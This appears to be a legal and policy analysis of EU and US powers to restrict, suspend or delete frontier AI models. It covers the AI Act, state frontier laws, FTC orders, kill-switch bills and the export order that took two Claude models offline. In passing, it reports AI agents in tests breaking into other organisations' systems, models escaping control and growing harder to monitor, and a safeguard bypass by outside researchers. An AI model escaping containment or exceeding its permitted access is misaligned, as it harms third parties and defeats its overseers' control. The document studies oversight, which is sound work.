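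The Commission seems to have been gathering facts without opening formal proceedings against anyone. In the passage that Constantin quotes from Virkkunen's speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said only that the AI Office had sent information requests, and she did not name the companies. In November she told Portuguese journalists that information requests always come first and that it was "also possible" to open investigations. Several news outlets nevertheless described an investigation as already under way. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) wrote that the EU was "investigating" both companies, and Punto Informatico wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed this in Dublin.

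On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Explaining the new questions, Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on providers to report their own failures, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

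An evaluation would be the obvious next step. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the AI Office would have to consult first, met on 18 November. Uuk's account of the meeting includes a review of technical developments but no proposed evaluation. The next meeting is expected in early March, although the Act does not require the AI Office to wait for a meeting. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

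### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge any stronger measure by arguing that the AI Act does not apply to tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before a company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

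The Commission rejects this argument, but its officials have explained the law in different ways. In September, the Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. But Punto Informatico quoted an unnamed official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, although the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

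The difference would matter if Larkfield were training a new model, L5, in a badly secured test environment. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, Larkfield would already be breaking the law, and the Commission could step in before anything went wrong. If the unnamed official is right, the Commission would have to wait until L5 had escaped and done some damage in the EU.

Several lawyers and politicians doubt that the Act reaches this far. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. Four members of the European Parliament say that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and that this leaves Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei,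 led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. His view carries some weight because he would have good reason to claim that the law he negotiated covers these incidents.

Part of the Act's text favours the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. This requirement would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before launch. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The preamble partly supports this view, because it exempts purely internal uses of a model only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

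However, the claim that the Act starts to apply when a model escapes seems to have little basis in the text. The exemption for testing ends when the company places the model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company does not supply a model by losing control of it. The Act does withdraw the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-in does not closely fit that definition.

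The Commission has a much better case if the model was already on sale in the EU when the test went wrong, because the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The Commission has asked which models caused the incidents, and the answer may determine how much of the dispute remains. If a model was released after the incident, the Commission could argue that the company should have dealt with the risks by the launch date.

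Even if the Commission won this argument, some of its powers would be of little use. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody has received. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also respond to a market restriction by saying it had shut down the model and moved to another one. He suggested limiting models' internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. That would address escapes more directly, but the Commission could probably order it only as a risk mitigation measure, which requires a completed evaluation.

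Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI developer should be able to make the same argument, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches, which suggests that regulators should examine the developer's conduct.

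No court has ruled on the Commission's use of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the August questions. Both already sell models in the EU, so they would have had little to gain by contesting a letter. A restriction or a fine would give them a much stronger reason to sue.

### The record under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has a longer record of enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Like the AI Act, the DSA requires large companies to assess and reduce the risks that their products create. The DSA figures in this table come mainly from inSüdthüringen.

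| | DSA, since April 2023 | AI Act rules for models, since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proceedings | More than a dozen | None announced |
| Preliminary findings of a breach | 20 | None announced |
| Fines | Three companies, €870 million in total | None announced |
| Cases closed on commitments | At least two | None announced |
| Temporary suspension of a service or model | None known | None announced |

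The three fines were €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. The fine for X came first, in December 2025, about two years and eight months after the Commission began supervising platforms. At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come in the spring of 2029.

Other cases have moved just as slowly. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in December 2026 that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta can still reply before any final decision. The Commission's investigation of X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok was also undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

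The Commission defends itself by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. Its handling of Meta fits this. It accepted commitments from the company, including one to make it easier to report illegal content, and closed one of its cases. Politis' *Κομισιόν* (2026) dates the acceptance to 30 November.

There is no public record of the Commission using the DSA's power to suspend a service temporarily. Before using it, the Commission must have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. It can then ask the regulator in the platform's home country to seek a court order, which is available only if the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The court can block the service for four weeks, with possible extensions.

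The Commission came closer to stopping part of a service in April 2024, when it announced that it intended to use a different power, interim measures, to suspend the reward programme in TikTok Lite. The app, which TikTok had launched in France and Spain, rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children. TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to keep the programme out of the EU, and the Commission closed the case.

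### How far the comparison carries over

The DSA record is a reasonable guide to how the Commission will handle fines under the AI Act. It will again have to prove its case against large companies with good lawyers, and it will have the same reasons to accept commitments. The procedure before a fine is also similar. The Commission is therefore unlikely to fine a leading developer in 2027.

This record is a weaker guide to how the Commission would restrict models, because it can act more directly under the AI Act. It does not need a national court to restrict a model, and it can request a measure under Article 93 without issuing preliminary findings. The facts may also be easier to establish. Proving that an app is addictive takes years of argument about evidence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly admitted that their agents entered other organisations' systems. The Commission's main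 difficulty would be showing that the Act applied to the tests.

Four months is also too short to reveal much about the Commission's intentions. In July, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early use of the new powers, said that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years", as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). By early February 2027, when the six months end, the AI Office will have had the August answers for several months and should have received replies to its November questions, so a lack of information will be a less convincing explanation for further inaction.

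If another incident forces the Commission to act quickly, TikTok Lite is probably a better precedent than the fines. The Commission would announce that it intended to restrict a model, and the developer would have a few days to switch off the dangerous function voluntarily. But TikTok gave up only a new rewards scheme in two countries, and a developer would be much less willing to give up a model that earns a large part of its European revenue.

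## What can American regulators and courts order?

An American regulator that wants to stop a developer from offering a model usually has to ask a judge for an injunction, typically under a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier developers, but those laws rely on fines. Several bills in Congress would let federal officials block or suspend a model, but none had become law by early December 2026. The main exception so far is the export-control order that forced two Claude models offline.

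### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models in every state.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, or failing to comply with its own safety framework, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) has a similar list that also includes failing to report an incident. Illinois penalises similar failures, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State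 Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalty amounts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who may sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
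| Express power to enjoin an unsafe deployment | None | None since a 2026 amendment | None that Latham & Watkins mention |
| Ban on deployment | None | Only if the developer has not filed a disclosure statement | None that Latham & Watkins mention |

These are small sums for a frontier developer. Larkfield takes in $1 million roughly every two hours. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was going through, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

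SB 53 allows injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. If Larkfield punished an engineer for reporting the missing assessment, a judge could order the company to stop the punishment, but could not use this provision to stop it from selling L4.

New York originally went much further. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to the National Law Review. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as "injunctive or declaratory relief", according to Counsel Stack's *New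 York § 1422* (2026). In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited New York's ban as the kind of recourse against careless companies that California's law lacked. The 2026 amendment then removed the ban and the clause on injunctions. It also cut the penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

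As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Even a developer with a very dangerous model could comply within hours, so the rule is a weak means of excluding developers from the market.

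A developer's own promises may restrict it more. Larkfield has to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. If Larkfield committed in the framework to test for cyberattacks before any major upgrade, it broke the law when it gave L4 the ability to work unattended. A court order to follow the framework would in effect require Larkfield to switch that ability off until it had done the tests.

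The weakness is that Larkfield writes the framework. In New York, it can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking the framework also gives Larkfield's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. From 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says their reports must describe any material deviations, but auditors will find few if the framework is vague.

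### Injunctions under state law

The three laws have no injunction clause, but state attorneys general can seek injunctions under older statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge enjoin any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and "unlawful" covers breaches of other laws. The attorney general could argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful practice and ask for an order to comply. In New York, Executive Law § 63(12) lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly acts illegally.

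Larkfield could reply that New York's legislators deliberately took injunctions out of the RAISE Act, so a judge should not put them back through another statute. This argument has some force, but the amended act states that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and § 63(12) existed long before it. No court has yet ruled on this, though a judge would probably accept that an injunction is possible in principle.

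These statutes let a judge enforce existing duties, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. The attorney general could probably get an injunction requiring the developer to publish a missing document or follow a framework. But to get L4 withdrawn for being dangerous, the attorney general would have to persuade the judge that selling it was unfair in itself.

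### The Federal Trade Commission

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

If Larkfield had advertised L4 as "fully tested", the FTC would have a simple deception case. But Larkfield could end the deception by changing the advertisement and keep selling the model. An unfairness claim would cover the model itself, but it would be harder to win. The FTC would have to show that injury was likely without the missing assessment, which might have shown how likely it was. Larkfield would also argue that cyberattacks mostly endanger hospitals and other outsiders, and it is unclear how far the word "consumers" covers them.

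The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge and, if it wins, order the company to stop the practice. It can instead go straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which provides for temporary and permanent injunctions. Many companies settle before a ruling and agree to an order.

Until 2021, the FTC also used section 13(b) to recover money. It won $1.27 billion this way from the payday lending businesses of Scott Tucker, who had misled borrowers about what their loans would cost. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b), which provides for injunctions, did not authorise courts to award money. The FTC can still seek refunds for consumers through a slower route, which generally starts with an administrative order or a breach of a specific rule.

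The decision did not affect the power to grant injunctions, so it made orders relatively more important. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It first has to get an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. By contrast, the European Commission can fine Larkfield for the skipped assessment at once but may struggle to order Larkfield to carry it out.

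### What a judge asks before granting an injunction

A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, which could take years, so the dispute about a fast-selling model would centre on a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the party asking for one must show four things:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
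- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest.

The FTC has an easier test under Section 13(b), which requires the judge to weigh the equities and the FTC's chance of winning but does not require proof of irreparable harm. Other agencies cannot assume the same treatment. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had to meet the ordinary four-part test because Congress had not clearly replaced it. In California, if a statute provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant proves otherwise.

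The FTC can also lose if the violation ends before it sues, because section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a case because the conduct had ended about five years before the FTC sued. If Larkfield finished its assessment before the lawsuit and had no plans to skip another, the FTC might have no case under section 13(b).

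The order must also be specific. When LabMD, a medical testing company, left patient data exposed, the FTC ordered it to set up a "reasonable" data security programme. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it did not specify what the company had to do, so a judge could not have enforced it. This is a serious problem for AI safety because experts still disagree about what counts as adequate protection. Judges may therefore find it easier to order a developer to turn a model off than to improve it.

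### Contempt and other penalties for disobeying

Contempt of a federal court's injunction can cost a company far more than the original penalty. LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, paid $12 million in 2010 to settle claims of false advertising and agreed to a court order requiring it to secure its customers' data. In 2015, it paid $100 million to settle claims that it had broken the order. Penalties for breaking one of the FTC's administrative orders can be even larger. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, but each day and perhaps each affected customer can count as a separate violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order.

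State penalties can be much weaker. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That would not deter Larkfield, although the judge could also hold it in contempt.

Larkfield could also argue that the order did not clearly bar its conduct. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not find someone in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. A vague order would therefore favour the developer, as it would under the AI Act.

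### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has issued several model deletion orders, but none against a frontier developer.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on. But the company had turned it on by default for most of them, and it used some of their photos to train face recognition software for business customers. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had collected without consent, and every model built with users' photos.

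WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2022, WW agreed to delete the data, destroy any models or algorithms built from it and pay $1.5 million. The FTC could demand money because the case involved a specific rule on children's privacy.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system wrongly flagged thousands of people, and staff followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. Rite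 Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only kept it from starting again.

The FTC relied mainly on the companies to confirm, in writing and under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. It could also demand records and interview employees. There appears to be no public record of an independent technical check that the models were gone. Such a check would be difficult, because an inspector can confirm that a model is missing from one server but cannot rule out a copy elsewhere. The orders still had force, because a false statement could lead to prosecution and an employee could report it.

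Deleting a frontier model could be a disproportionate remedy. Everalbum's face recognition depended heavily on photos the company should not have used, whereas L4 learned from a large part of the public internet. If Larkfield had obtained 0.1% of the data unlawfully, a strict deletion order would still destroy the whole model. A judge might prefer to make Larkfield delete the unlawful data, pay for it or train the next model without it. If Larkfield had used L4's answers to train L5, the FTC would have to decide whether L5, too, was "derived" from the unlawful data.

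### The reversal of the Rytr order

FTC orders usually last for 20 years, but the agency can cancel them. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the tool could produce detailed reviews unrelated to the user's experience, which would let Rytr's customers flood the market with fakes. The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials.

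The FTC cancelled this order a year later. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December 2025 the FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr had not met the legal requirements for a breach. The law had not changed, but Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024, was now chairman.

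Rytr shows that an order can depend on who runs the agency, but it is a special case because the order punished a company for what its customers might do with a lawful tool. The FTC's complaint identified no published fake review. Deletion orders have had broader support. The FTC's Republicans and Democrats voted unanimously for the Everalbum settlement under a Republican chairman. A future FTC would therefore find it easier to cancel an order against a model that might help criminals than one against a model built on stolen data.

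### Investigations of AI companies

An investigation lets a regulator demand documents and testimony, but it does not stop anyone from selling a model. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The FTC used its power to study industries, which does not require it to suspect a breach.

State attorneys general have been more direct. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI over sexual images of real people made with its chatbot Grok. Two days later, he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. Such a letter is not binding, but it warns the company that the attorney general may go to court and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

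The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have unusual influence over OpenAI, because a charity controls the company and they supervise charities. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed them not to object. In return, it agreed, among other things, to let a safety committee of the charity's board halt a model's release. Neither attorney general can halt a release directly, and the arrangement does not apply to developers without OpenAI's history. But it is one of the few arrangements in American law that explicitly provide for stopping a frontier model on safety grounds.

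More investigations are likely in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and took over the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Several incoming committee chairs have promised to examine AI companies.

### Bills to block deployment

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over what the department asked for, including the model itself, but they would not have to pass the tests. If the department found that L4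 could shut down a power grid, Larkfield could still release it unless Congress passed a further law.

Members of the House of Representatives introduced three other bills in 2026 that would go further.

| Bill | Who decides | When officials could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | The developer refuses to take part in testing | Not passed |
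| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside testing | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; sponsors revising it |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | The developer has not followed the agency's recommendations | In committee |

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it, and could generally deploy it only after following the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline.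 If the agency had too few staff to meet it, models would therefore be approved by default.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test. The bill also covers a system only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. L4 would qualify, but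 its successor would seem to be exempt at launch, when regulators would know least about it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill has the most detailed procedure of the four. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that it will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

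Suppose the Secretary learns that criminals are about to use L4 against hospitals. He can issue a provisional order. He must normally let Larkfield respond and fix the problem first, but he can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as Larkfield receives it. Larkfield then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if he finds that the danger still exists. He must lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

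Larkfield could not ask a court to review the provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed that the law was unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales with no appeal except to the department that issued the order. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. This gives one political appointee a lot of power, but letting developers delay orders in court for months would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

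The bill also deals with problems that the EU's rules leave open. An order would cover models that Larkfield uses only internally, modified versions of L4, and new models trained largely on L4's outputs, so Larkfield could not evade the order by renaming the model. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, with every day counting as a new violation, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

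If Larkfield disobeyed, the Attorney General could ask a federal court in Washington to enforce the order. Under the bill, the court "shall issue" an injunction "without the showing of irreparable harm", so the Attorney General would avoid the problem the labour board had in *Starbucks*. Judges might still claim some discretion despite the words "shall issue", as the Supreme Court allowed under a similarly worded price control law in *Hecht*.

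These emergency powers would not help with Larkfield's skipped assessment unless there was evidence of an imminent catastrophe. For ordinary breaches of the bill's transparency rules, the federal Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day and an injunction. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive incident reports could do the same. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly gives them the power to seek injunctions.

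In exchange, the bill as introduced would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting. This could make much of the three state laws unenforceable, although general consumer protection laws would survive. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would also preserve stricter state laws, but the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

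The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as espionage, could still use another power.

### Prospects in Congress

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had hoped that a committee would start amending it in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The FRONTIER Act was still under revision in late November.

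The new Congress will probably be more receptive, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of frontier models and expressly ruled out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing, so he might well veto a bill that required federal approval. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and about 60% of the House. They will need Republican votes both to end debate in the Senate, which usually takes 60 votes, and to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. All four bills have at least one Republican sponsor, but overriding a veto would take dozens more Republican votes.

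## What happened when the US government forced two Claude models offline?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department dropped the licence requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic built a new safeguard and promised to work more closely with the government. The order was preventive, and no official or court found that Anthropic had broken a law.

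### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations, blocked requests that might help a hacker and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

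Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company had told officials about the upcoming launch several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic itself says officials explicitly approved it.

The events began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

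On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that they told the company to fix the flaw or take the models off the market, and that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to a foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic disabled both models that night, three days after launching them.

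### How an "is informed" letter works

American export controls mostly work through published rules. A company checks its product, the destination and the buyer against these rules to see whether it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. But BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a given export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies at once and that BIS does not have to consult the public first.

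BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule. A typical letter might bar a manufacturer from selling a certain machine to a certain Chinese factory without a licence, but let it keep selling to everyone else. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person and every country.

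The order was in practice a suspension, although it formally imposed only a licence requirement and Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply. Anthropic could hardly have applied separately for each of its foreign users, and it could not legally serve them while it waited. Because existing customers lost access too, Anthropic described the order as "recalling" a commercial model.

The letter rested on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited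 this risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but gave no facts to support it.

Both provisions fit the order awkwardly. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order also cut off users from other countries, such as a Canadian hospital or a Japanese student. The department could argue that a Chinese intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country, so a ban on China alone would achieve little. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

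The difficulty with section 4817 is its process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes consulting other departments and notifying the public. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own bills on emergency AI orders the following month.

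Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said at a hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS can therefore send these letters quickly, and nobody outside the Commerce Department has to check them.

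### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with some exceptions for refugees. Organisations not incorporated in the United States also count. The definition covers a French student in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. If Anthropic had blocked internet addresses outside the United States, it would still have broken the order each time the student logged in. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order applied immediately.

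A few weeks' notice might have made a narrower shutdown possible, at least for businesses that could check their employees' nationality. Because the order came so quickly, it affected more people than its wording covered. Customers in the United States whom Lutnick had not said he wanted to cut off lost both models for at least two weeks.

Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access. Rozenshtein points out that such controls can bar the researchers a company needs to fix the problem. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 until 26 June.

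### Is using a model remotely an export?

Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check some software, and the model runs in a data centre in Virginia. She receives the answer in France, but the model stays in the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything.

The clearest case for an export would involve the model's weights, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. If Anthropic sent the weights to France, that would be an ordinary export. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreign employee in San Francisco handle them would count as an export to that employee's home country if the weights are controlled technology. But customers never receive the weights, so this argument covers only some of Anthropic's staff.

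To reach ordinary customers, the Commerce Department had to treat access to the model as a "release" of its technology. But in advisory opinions on cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use without a transfer of technology or source code was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies rely on them widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, in a 2016 rule, BIS said potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology itself.

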